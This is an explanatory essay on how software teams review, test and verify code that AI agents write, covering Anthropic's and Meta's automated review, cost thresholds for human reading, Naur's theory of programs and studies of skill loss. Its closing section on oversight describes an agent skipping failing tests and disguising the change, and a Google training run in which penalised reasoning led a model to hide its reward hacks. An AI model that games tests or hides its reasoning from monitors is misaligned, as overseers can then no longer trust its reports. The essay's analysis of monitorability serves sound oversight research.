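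The correct answers that tests check for can also change. *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) gives an example in which a number in the design for a shopping cart changed from 30 days to 90. The old tests still passed and every requirement was still linked to a test, but the tests didn't include the new number. In another experiment, Eisele used two formal tools to check descriptions of a stock-keeping program. One found a sequence of events in which two customers could both reserve the last item, and the other checked a rule of arithmetic. Because both tools worked on descriptions, neither proved anything about the Java code that would run.

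An agent can translate a written policy into a formal specification, but somebody then has to check that the meaning hasn't changed. This is difficult even in mathematics. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) collects cases in which AI systems changed a text's meaning when translating it into Lean. In one case, the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written proof. Lean's check is still valid for the formal proof, but it doesn't verify the written one. The paper also argues mathematically that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical language. A program may still succeed in most cases, but people need some way to notice when it hasn't.

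Some parts of an application may be impossible to specify precisely. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what the engine must do, but no formula describes a comfortable seat. However, people can judge an interface by using it, without reading its code.

A business can often isolate the parts of its software that have short specifications, such as the rule that a payment must never go through twice, and ask for proofs of those parts. For the rest, it depends on tests and on people who know what the business wants. These people may have less to read than before, but they read the specification and the tests, and a mistake there can affect every program that agents write to satisfy them.

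### Security and later changes

A low failure rate in tests is poor evidence of security, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. In the checkout example, a fault that affects one order in 10,000 would rarely trouble ordinary customers, but a thief who found it could trigger it every time. Random tests still find many security bugs, especially if they focus on strange inputs.

Proofs suit security better than tests because they can cover every input, including those an attacker might look for. A proof that a library never makes a memory error rules out a whole class of attacks. But a program that uses the library could still give a former employee access to the payroll, unless the specification says who may see what. A proof also depends on its model of the machine. Attackers have worked out secret keys by measuring how long a program takes, and a proof that covers only the program's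 outputs doesn't protect against that. Someone reading the code might notice a suspicious function that no one had thought to forbid, though in a million lines that is partly luck.

Tests and proofs don't measure how easy the code will be to change. The agents in *SlopCodeBench* could pass the tests at one stage and still leave a program that cost more to extend at the next. To estimate this, a team could have agents make a few typical changes to a copy of the code and record the cost and the failures. That would test Beck's futures instead of the program's features, but only for the kinds of change the team thought of.

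Good tests and proofs make changes safer. Given a complete specification, an agent can rewrite a slow or tangled program from scratch, as Sernau and his colleagues did with the Riemann proof. When the requirements change, someone has to revise the specification, and agents may have to redo the proof. The hardest case is an old business system whose customers rely on behaviour that nobody wrote down. A rewritten version can pass every test and still drop a discount that one large customer has received for years. Before replacing such a system, someone has to find out what it does now, by reading the code or by having an agent explain it and checking the explanation against real transactions.

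## How do teams decide what a person must still read?

Agents now produce changes faster than people can read them. In Anthropic's main repository, the number of changes merged per day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Claude Code has a separate repository, where Claude writes about 90 per cent of the code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains how the team chooses which changes need human review. The team asks what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, is the right one to catch it, because it considers "did a human read the code?" too crude a question.

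The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no increase in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change, how much they comment and how long each change waits for them.

### One change, from laptop to users

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to add a setting to Claude Code. A typical change goes through these steps:

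1. Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter. A second agent, which starts without the first one's conversation, reviews the change.
2. The engineer opens a pull request. Automated tests run on several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge.
3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the findings that survive by severity.
4. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
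5. A classifier, a model that sorts changes by risk, decides whether zero, one or two people must approve. Changes to some files always need a person.
6. The change joins a merge queue, which runs the checks again with the change applied to the latest code.
7. Anthropic's employees try the setting first. It sits behind a flag, a switch that lets the team turn a feature off quickly.
8. The setting goes to users who get the latest version, and later to those on the stable version. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems, and they can repair the code, turn off the flag or revert the change.

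Agents also handle much of the work between these steps. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command, /ship, that has Claude open a pull request, fix the review findings it judges valid, and then watch the request for up to seven days, dealing with failed tests and reviewers' comments.

Anthropic reduced the human role in code review in stages. According to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, approving changes was "still a human call", so the automated reviewer didn't do it. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, from June, the team's director, Fiona Fung, still wanted people to judge legal risk, security-sensitive code and whether a feature makes a good product. By October, the classifier could decide that a change needed no human approval. By November, other companies could use a similar system, described in Anthropic's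 *Claude Approvals*, to let Claude give some of the approvals.

### More changes, fewer reverts

From June to September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 per cent. These figures are only limited evidence that the review process was responsible, because Anthropic also released better models and tools in those months, and the mix of changes may have shifted. For example, if agents split their work into smaller pull requests, the reverted share could fall without any improvement in review.

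The share of changes reverted can also fall even if just as many faults get through, because as agents get faster at repairs, a team may fix a bad change instead of undoing it. Customers notice the number of failures more than the share, and the number of reverts can rise while the share falls. A team that reverts 5 per cent of 1,000 changes has 50 reverts, but if it later reverts 3 per cent of 2,000 changes, it has 60.

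### Reviewers with the same blind spots

The blogger paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, admires the process but objects that every AI reviewer in it is Claude. If five reviewers each missed 30 per cent of serious bugs and their mistakes were independent, all five would miss a given bug about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If they all missed the same bugs, that figure would be 30 per cent, and four of the reviewers would add nothing. Voting can't catch a bug they all miss, because the agents vote only on bugs that one of them has reported. They might also dismiss a real bug for the same wrong reason.

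In paddo's process, a model from another company reviews each change after Claude does, and Claude then checks the second model's findings. The logs contain 51 cases in which both models reviewed the same change. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug, such as a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timed out, or a way for one user to read another's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

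The figure of 29 probably overstates how much Claude missed. Twelve of the cases come from one large change, and developers had added code between some of the reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. The logs also don't show how many of the bugs a second review by Claude would have found. In a separate benchmark, paddo found that models repeat their mistakes. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. The benchmark covered writing code rather than reviewing it, but the result makes it plausible that a different model is a better second reviewer than the same model.

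The analysis of past incidents that Osmani cites also suggests that automated review isn't enough by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that Claude would have stopped only about one in three of the bugs involved. The company's engineers had already missed all of these bugs, so the estimate measures what Claude adds to their work. It doesn't show what would happen without human review, because it excludes the bugs that people caught in time to prevent an incident.

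### Fifty rounds in one night

One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team also found a reviewer spending most of its effort on code that predated the change, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). paddo set no limit on rounds, and on the large change each round turned up more bugs in the refund code. Many were real, but some may have come from fixes made in the previous round.

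An agent that looks for problems tends to find some, even in code that works. The AI company Imbue (2026) had a model review 15 solutions that already passed every test. The model raised issues with eight of them, mostly asking for more tests. In rare cases, other agents broke working code when they acted on such findings. Review helped in other cases. One solution went from passing 22 of 23 tests to passing all 23 after agents addressed the two issues a reviewer had found.

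Osmani notes in *The Code Nobody Reads* that Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1 per cent of their reviewer's findings as incorrect. This figure isn't comparable with the quarter in paddo's logs, because Claude checked every finding for paddo, whereas a busy engineer may ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

The Claude Code team has a better way to judge its reviewer. It turns every past incident into a test case, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the reviewer then catches more of the old bugs. This is close to applying Sutton's argument, since people define success but needn't prescribe how the agents look for bugs. But the test cases include only failures that somebody noticed, so a reviewer could score well and still miss a new kind of fault.

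### The costs of checking and undoing

In the same essay, Osmani argues that two things determine how fast a team or an industry can stop reading its code. One is how much it takes to check work that nobody has read, and the other is how much it takes to undo a failure that the checks miss. He admits that he isn't neutral, because he helps build a coding agent. He also co-wrote the Claude Code team's account of its process.

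His rule helps explain the team's exceptions. According to paddo, people must still approve changes to billing, the auto-updater and the files that define the automated checks. If Claude Code charges customers the wrong amount, somebody has to find and refund them. A broken auto-updater could stop the team from delivering a fix. A mistake in the files that define the checks makes every later change harder to verify.

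The two costs also vary widely between teams. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The solo developer has almost nothing to undo, but the team may have customers who depend on behaviour that no test covers, so both costs are high.

Teams can make checking easier, as StrongDM did by building copies of the services its software depends on, and they can make failures easier to undo with feature flags and gradual releases. But some failures can't be undone. Even if a team restores yesterday's code in minutes, it can't recall customer data that has leaked.

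### When is reading worth the money?

Suppose 0.5 per cent of a team's changes contain a serious fault, a person reading a faulty change has a 30 per cent chance of catching the fault, and each reading costs $100 of the person's time. Reading 1,000 changes then costs $100,000 and catches, on average, 1.5 of the five faults. That is about $67,000 for each fault caught, so reading every change is worth the money only if an uncaught fault would cost more than that.

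In general, the threshold is r/(p × c), where r is the cost of reading one change, p is the share of changes with a serious fault, and c is the share of those faults that a reader catches. The result depends heavily on p, which is why it helps to sort changes by risk:

| Share of changes with a serious fault | Reading pays if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | $6,700 |
| 0.5% | $67,000 |
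| 0.05% | $667,000 |

Automated review raises the threshold. If it runs first and removes a third of the faults, about 3.3 remain in 1,000 changes. A person who catches 30 per cent of those finds about one fault, at a cost of $100,000. If people and the AI reviewer tend to notice the same faults, the person may catch only 15 per cent of what is left, which raises the threshold to $200,000. It therefore makes sense to give human reviewers the kinds of changes on which the AI reviewer does badly.

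The calculation leaves out everything a reviewer does besides finding faults, such as learning how the system works. If a team values that other work at $40 a change, the net cost of reading is $60 and the original threshold falls from $67,000 to $40,000. At Anthropic's volume of 30,000 changes a day, reading them all at $100 each would cost $3 million a day.

Few teams know their own values for these quantities. The share of faults that readers catch is probably the easiest to measure, because a team could give people old changes that caused incidents, much as the Claude Code team does with its AI reviewer. This would only work with readers who don't remember the incidents.

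### Letting a risk score decide

Meta has tried sorting changes by risk on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average developer submitted 51 per cent more changes than a year earlier, and that the changes had about twice as many lines. Agents accounted for most of the growth. The share of changes reviewed within a day was falling.

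The company's system, RADAR, gives each change a score that predicts how likely it is to cause an incident. By default, a change that a person wrote can skip prior review only if its score is among the safest 5 per cent. For agents, the limit can be as loose as the safest 50 per cent, because those agents do narrow, repetitive jobs such as deleting unused code, and each kind of job must have gone 60 days without causing an incident. A language model then reads the change and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Changes by agents merge after a delay in which a person can still reject them.

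RADAR had merged about 332,000 changes by the time of the paper. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. Adams and colleagues point out that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. Since RADAR is meant to select safe changes, one would expect a large difference even if its review added nothing.

In the paper's example of how the score works, the riskiest 10 per cent of changes include 60 per cent of those that cause incidents, and the other 90 per cent include the remaining 40 per cent. The incident rate in the risky group is then (60/10) ÷ (40/90), or 13.5 times the rate in the rest. RADAR also uses stricter limits and several other filters, so selection could account for much of the fiftyfold difference.

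The result is still useful, because a team deciding where people should read needs to know which changes rarely cause trouble, and Meta seems able to predict this. If a team's safest changes had a fiftieth of the fault rate in the invented example, reading them would save money only if a failure cost more than $3.3 million. Meta could test whether human review still helps by sending a random sample of RADAR's low-risk changes to people and comparing their incident rate with that of the rest. It has already relaxed one limit, from the safest 25 per cent of changes to the safest 50, and reports no loss of safety.

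### Approving without reading

Rules like these determine who must approve a change, but a person can approve it without reading much of it. At Anthropic, according to Osmani, the approver decides how closely to look. The typical engineer there merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Osmani writes that nobody reads eight times as much code carefully. He also mentions an engineer at another large company whose post about spending the day pressing enter on unread code reached more than eight million people.

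With Claude Approvals, a team writes its rules in a policy file, which might require two people for billing code and one for test data. If several rules apply to a change, the strictest one counts. The documentation warns that a change can still merge without anybody but its author having looked at it. If the policy requires one person, the author can be that person. If it requires none, a bot's change can merge unseen. A team can also set a rule under which Claude approves changes that no person or model has reviewed, because Claude's approval doesn't automatically start a review.

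People must therefore still read the policy file. The /ship command has a safeguard of this kind. It will not commit changes to files that set rules, including those in the policy's folder, so a person has to commit them by hand.

Osmani wants every change to have a person who owns the decision to ship it, even if that person hasn't read every line. This makes clear who must answer for a failure, but that person may not be able to explain it.

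### Where regulations apply

Regulation can keep a person in the process even where the expected benefit of reading the code is small. RADAR never automatically merges code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that requires public companies to maintain controls over their financial reporting. Adams and colleagues explain that the constraints in such areas require human judgement. This is Meta's policy, and it doesn't prove that the law requires a person to read each change. But a company has to convince its auditors that its controls work, and a named person's approval is easier to defend than a risk score.

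Expectations are more detailed in aviation. Under DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software that the industry body RTCA published in 2011, developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code to the requirement that justifies it. They must also review or analyse the source code, and for the most critical software, someone other than the author must do much of this checking.

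Under the same standard, developers can rely on a tool without verifying its output only if they first qualify it, by producing evidence that it is dependable enough for that use. A code generator that follows fixed rules is far easier to qualify than a language model. A second model used as the reviewer would also have to be qualified if nobody checked its reviews. An agent could still write software for an aircraft, but people or qualified tools would have to check the result against each requirement, so the manufacturer would save less than a web company does.

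## What is lost when nobody understands the system?

A person who reviews a change learns something about the system, even if the change has no faults. A team that merges more changes unread saves reviewers' time but loses what they would have learned. How much this matters depends on what developers know that the code, tests and documents don't record.

### A program's theory

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought this knowledge was the main product of programming. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that programmers build a "theory" of how a program handles some part of the world, and that the code and documents are secondary. He took this sense of the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. According to Naur, a programmer with the theory of a program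 can do three things that go beyond its documents:

1. Explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world.
2. Justify why each part is the way it is.
3. See how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and so find a change that fits.

In Naur's main example, group A had written a compiler and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code and a lot of written discussion of the design, and it sent its plans to group A for advice. In several major cases, group B had failed to use facilities that the compiler already had and that its documents discussed at length. It proposed patches instead, which would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Group A noticed this immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After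 about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

Naur also describes a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years, and they couldn't think of any more documentation that would help. Programmers who ran individual installations had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

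These are two anecdotes without a comparison group, but they describe a loss that tests could miss. Group B's patches might all have worked, adding features to the compiler even as it lost what Beck calls futures.

Naur calls a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if people still use it. The death becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He considers it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and advises a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

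He also argued that there is no right method for building a theory, so programmers should decide for themselves which techniques to use and in what order. His argument therefore supports keeping people who understand the program, but it does not support any particular process. A team could accept it and still let agents choose their own methods.

### Could a model have the theory?

Naur thought only people could have the theory of a program. He argued that nobody can write rules for recognising that a new demand resembles a feature the program already has, just as nobody can write rules for when two faces or two tunes are alike. In 1985 this seemed to exclude computers. But neural networks have since learned to recognise faces without written rules, so Naur's argument no longer rules out a model having such a theory.

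The evidence on whether today's agents have a theory of the programs they work on is mixed. An agent that starts a new session is in much the same position as group B, with the code and documents but no memory of designing the program. The programs in *SlopCodeBench*, where agents kept adding to functions that were already too complicated, resemble the compiler after its ten years of additions. But the best agents' scores on FrontierCode suggest that they can sometimes find a change that fits a program's design.

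Developers can also write down more of the theory. Anthropic's *Onboarding Claude Code like a new developer* describes Skyline, a program developed over 17 years. Its maintainer found that every session with Claude felt like starting from scratch, so he treated Claude as a trainee. He explained enough for one limited project, then used that project to improve the notes for the next. This is a customer story from a company that sells the agent, but the method is close to Naur's advice that new programmers work closely with people who already have the theory. It also needed a maintainer who had the theory and could correct the notes.

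Group B already had good explanations of the program, but it didn't know what to look for. Group A helped by examining group B's plans and pointing out problems that group B hadn't asked about. A model that can explain any part of a program on demand is useful, but a team that wants the kind of help group A gave should also have it criticise designs.

People may also fail to learn from a good explanation. A later commentary on Naur, also titled *Programming as Theory Building*, compares learning a program's theory to learning to snowboard. Someone who has the theory can answer questions and save a learner a lot of time, but the learner still has to build their own version by working on the program.

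### What reviewers learn from each other

In the 2013 Microsoft study that Osmani cites, developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, yet only 14 per cent of the comments concerned defects. Much of the rest was teaching and sharing context, which can help a team pass on a program's theory.

The number of review comments doesn't measure how much each was worth or what anyone remembered. One comment that prevents a leak of customer data may matter more than 50 about style. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent after the company introduced its automated reviewer. But if one agent writes a comment and another acts on it, the code may improve without any person learning anything.

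Edward Yang, who works on the machine-learning library PyTorch, argues in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* that review within a team should mainly bring people into agreement. Language models tend to write overly defensive code, which checks for conditions that the rest of the system already rules out. When a colleague's pull request contains such checks, Yang comments to the colleague instead of sending his comments straight to an agent, because the colleague let the checks through, perhaps without knowing what the system guarantees. Once they agree on that, the colleague can have the agent fix similar problems without involving Yang.

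When Yang submits code that a model wrote, he wants the reviewer to learn how the code works. If he finds a fix hard to understand, he has the model try other approaches until the change is obviously correct. He thinks people have to maintain a shared vision of what the system should do because models have no memory and must rediscover the system each time they run. Models have less to rediscover when they can read notes like Skyline's. But notes can't settle a disagreement between two people about what the system should do, so Yang's argument for review doesn't depend entirely on models forgetting.

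### The Claude Code team's claim

Wang also says that code review serves two purposes, finding problems before release and building a shared understanding of the codebase. But InfoQ reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. In *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, the pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026) quotes the team as adding that "we don't think anyone needs to". As claudenews understands it, this is because the model can explain whatever part a person needs at the time. The pace of change also supports this view, since anyone who learned the whole codebase would soon be out of date.

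claudenews accepts that many teams already manage with partial understanding, but considers it a much stronger claim that nobody needs more. The commentator also asks how the team would notice a confident mistake if Claude both writes the code and explains it. Asking the same model again may not help. Models tend to repeat their mistakes when they write code, as paddo found, and they could repeat a wrong explanation in the same way.

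The team's best evidence is its falling share of reverted changes, which suggests it can release software without anyone understanding all of it. But that record covers only a few months, and Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, still leads the team. In Naur's terms the program is alive, because people who know the reasons behind its design still decide how it changes. The team's record so far can't show how it would manage without them.

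### Learning with an assistant

Whether people can build a theory while AI does much of the work is partly a question about learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with engineers who were learning Trio, a Python library for handling several operations at once. InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as 52 mostly junior engineers with at least a year of weekly Python experience. None of them knew Trio. They completed two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

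Anthropic, which employs the researchers, reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it 67 per cent. That is a difference of 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's average about a quarter lower, not "17 per cent lower" as news reports often say. The difference is 0.738 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average engineer without AI did better than about 77 per cent of those with it. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test the skill people need most when an agent's code goes wrong. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

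The engineers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. But they chose how to use it, so the ones who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had studied with AI did better than other students on a test taken without it. Access to AI increased what they learned in the session by about a quarter, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The students weren't learning to program. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews such experiments and finds that the benefits went mainly to people who asked for explanations. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, using AI made people perform worse when they later worked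 without it, mostly those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

Competitive programmers show a similar pattern over a longer period. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was doing their practice for them improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. The study is observational, so it can't rule out that people who were already losing interest relied more on AI.

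### Do people understand the code they had AI write?

Learning a library is different from knowing one's own system. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) note in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* that none of the 95 code comprehension experiments in one survey tested people on code they had written themselves. They ran such a test with 35 students, academics and professional developers.

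Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The tasks included calculating grades and invoices. The experimenter then put small errors into all three programs, such as a minus sign instead of a plus, and asked the participant to find them. The experimenter didn't tell participants about this step beforehand, because they might then have studied the code more closely than usual.

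The participants finished the programming tasks significantly faster with the assistant. Afterwards, they found 11 per cent more errors in the code they had written by hand than in the code they had written with the assistant, and spent about 20 per cent less time looking for them. These are modest differences in a small group. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

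The programs were tiny, and participants searched them soon after writing them. The assistant was also weak by current standards. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grading task, it failed in all ten first attempts, so participants had to work on its code themselves. A strong agent would have left them less to do, and they might have learned less. Oertel and colleagues cite a study consistent with this, in which Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The students who used the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what was in their own code and what it was for.

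Two smaller experiments they cite found no such loss. Qiao and colleagues gave 15 people an existing codebase and found that GitHub Copilot helped them finish tasks without changing how well they understood the code. Participants who often checked the results understood more. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference among 21 developers, though those who let AI steer their work struggled without it. With so few participants, both experiments could have missed a moderate effect.

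In *Echoes of AI*, developers who took over someone else's code did about as well whether or not that person had used AI. Together with the results on people's own code, this suggests that AI-assisted code needn't be harder to read, but that the developers who write it lose part of their usual advantage in understanding it. That would matter most to a team that relies on a change's author to repair it when it fails.

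ezyang, in *Read Less, Steer More*, has advice for developers who want to understand every line. They should treat the model as a very fast typist, make it justify anything that looks odd, and have it do things their way. Beginners should spend some time approving each edit as it appears. This fits the evidence that engaged participants understood more, but it gives up some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

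### When agents also handle the failures

A developer who doesn't understand a program may learn about it by repairing it, but some teams now leave the repairs to agents too. In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers described accepting working code before they could explain it. One said of bugs that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". That developer's team relied on regression tests to confirm the repair.

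Practitioners' accounts in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) suggest that losing understanding can become a cycle. People who accept an AI's judgement instead of forming their own lose understanding, which gives them more reason to accept its judgement. The loss can go unnoticed while the tests pass and the team keeps releasing features. A code review reveals it only if the reviewer asks about the author's reasoning and assumptions as well as what the code does.

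These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is or how much it slows engineers down in an emergency. Research on other kinds of automation gives some reason to worry. Operators get less practice for the rare cases a machine leaves to them when it handles the routine ones. A company could measure this by having engineers diagnose an old incident without an agent every few months and recording how long they take.

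### Partial understanding and none

It is true that nobody ever fully understood a large system, but this doesn't contradict Naur. He mentions a commercial system with 500 programmers, and he places the theory of a program in the team rather than in one person's head. The danger is that nobody may understand some parts of the system.

Suppose a system has 20 parts and each of ten engineers understands four of them, chosen at random. The chance that nobody understands a particular part is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so on average there are about two parts that nobody understands. If each engineer understands only one part, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, and the average to about twelve parts. No engineer understands the whole system in either case, but the second team has a much bigger problem. A real team can do better than chance by deciding who learns what.

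The kind of understanding that remains also matters. A developer at the online shop may not know which file rounds the tax, but still know that the shop must round it once per basket, and why. If an agent reports that the program correctly rounds the tax on every item, she can tell that something is wrong. If nobody at the shop knew the rule, that report would seem as plausible as a correct one. The developer has the part of Naur's theory that connects the program to the world, and she can ask an agent about the rest.

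Oertel and colleagues likewise judge a person's understanding by whether it is enough for a particular task. A team could test this by asking the person responsible for a part of the system to predict what a proposed change will affect, then comparing the prediction with what happens. The team could also insert a false statement into an agent's explanation and see whether anyone objects. If nobody can do better than a newcomer with the same documents and agent, the team no longer has the theory of that part.

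Some tools are designed to preserve this knowledge as agents change the code. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) tests a graph of the codebase that developers can inspect and edit while they work with an agent. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 16 participants in which a graph-based interface shifted developers' understanding towards how components relate to one another. That understanding may be the right thing to preserve if people no longer read individual functions.

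A team doesn't need to understand every part of a system equally well. Naur's advice to discard a dead program is much easier to follow when agents can write a new one in days. The team may not need anyone who understands the code of a compression library if the library has a complete specification. But it does need people who remember why the shop's refund rules are as they are, because otherwise the agents that rewrite the program will have nobody to ask.

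## Does work that people cannot follow weaken oversight of AI?

People also read an agent's work to check on the agent. Suppose the online shop's agent can't get the refund tests to pass, so it changes a setting to make the system skip them. The changed setting is in the code, where a reader might find it. The commit message, a short note attached to each saved change, should give the reason. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and the agent might state there that skipping the tests is the quickest way to finish.

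If the agent hides the setting in code that nobody can follow, calls the change a clean-up and writes down no reasoning, a reviewer has little to go on except the log of its commands. The shop would then lose monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

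### Judging the steps or judging the result

Ought (2022), a research group building an AI research assistant, placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In a process-based system, people divide a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each. In an outcome-based system, they supervise only the final result and let training adjust everything else. Most systems fall in between.

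Ought preferred to supervise the process rather than the results. Its examples include programmers, who expect an algorithm to work because they have reasoned about what each function does, and the engineers of the James Webb Space Telescope, who relied on a well-understood plan for unfolding it. The engineers couldn't launch a hundred telescopes and keep the design that worked best. Ought argued that the results of many other important tasks come too late to learn from. It also argued that a system rewarded for measured results will eventually game the measure. The system has fewer opportunities to do this if people understand the role of every component.

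The first argument applies directly to maintainability, since nobody can wait five years to find out whether today's code was easy to change. But Ought conceded that training a whole system for results almost always does better on any single measure, and called the history of machine learning "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". It also conceded that the parts of a system trained this way lose their separate meanings. For example, MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, has a component that looks like a model of the game, but because training adjusts all the components together, the component need not represent anything a player would recognise.

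A reader objected in a comment on Ought's post that people have limited time for supervision and may do more good by spending it on a better specification of the result than on improving a complicated process. StrongDM's team made much the same choice when it stopped reading code and put its effort into scenarios.

### Why laboratories chose results

For a while, supervising a model's steps looked better than supervising only its final answers, even for performance. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (2023), OpenAI compared two models that judged solutions to maths problems, one trained on feedback about each step (process supervision) and the other on feedback about final answers. The model trained with process supervision was much more reliable. OpenAI hoped that the method would prove "both more performant and more aligned", but said it didn't know whether the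 result would hold outside maths.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had less success. In its January 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason at length, it listed step-level rewards among its failed attempts and gave three reasons:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and people couldn't label enough steps by hand.
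3. If a second model scores the steps, the model in training learns to exploit its mistakes, and retraining the scorer is expensive.

DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and a simple format instead. The two laboratories' results are compatible. OpenAI used its judge to choose among finished solutions, and DeepSeek agreed that such judges are useful for ranking answers. A model has far more opportunities to find the judge's weak points during reinforcement learning than when the judge only ranks finished answers.

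The first version of DeepSeek's model solved hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

Developers of coding agents can still add rewards for the process, as Cursor does when it penalises unfinished to-do lists. But DeepSeek's third reason also applies to these rewards and to any score for readable code.

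### A penalty in the wrong place

If a model's reasoning shows that it is about to cheat, an obvious response is to penalise that reasoning. Google did this by accident in one training run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes at length. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

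During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Somebody who searched the reasoning for admissions would have found fewer hacks by the end, even though the number this search could not find had roughly quadrupled.

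In a comparable run where the scoring system could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacks, though one small pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

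The same could happen to commit messages. If training rewards messages that reviewers like, a model may learn to write reassuring ones whether or not they are accurate. A developer who wants to use a record as evidence therefore has to be careful about training on it.

### Models that need to write less down

Written reasoning can also become less useful without any such mistake, because a model may become able to reason without writing its reasoning down, or may learn to control what it writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how different parts of training affect these two abilities. Models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to a model's architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models generated, can make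 a model better at controlling its written reasoning.

OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes that models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Outcome-based training is only part of the cause, so a laboratory that went back to supervising every step would still have models that can do more and more of the work without writing anything down.

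AISI has seen the change in its own pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI had warned of this in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change.

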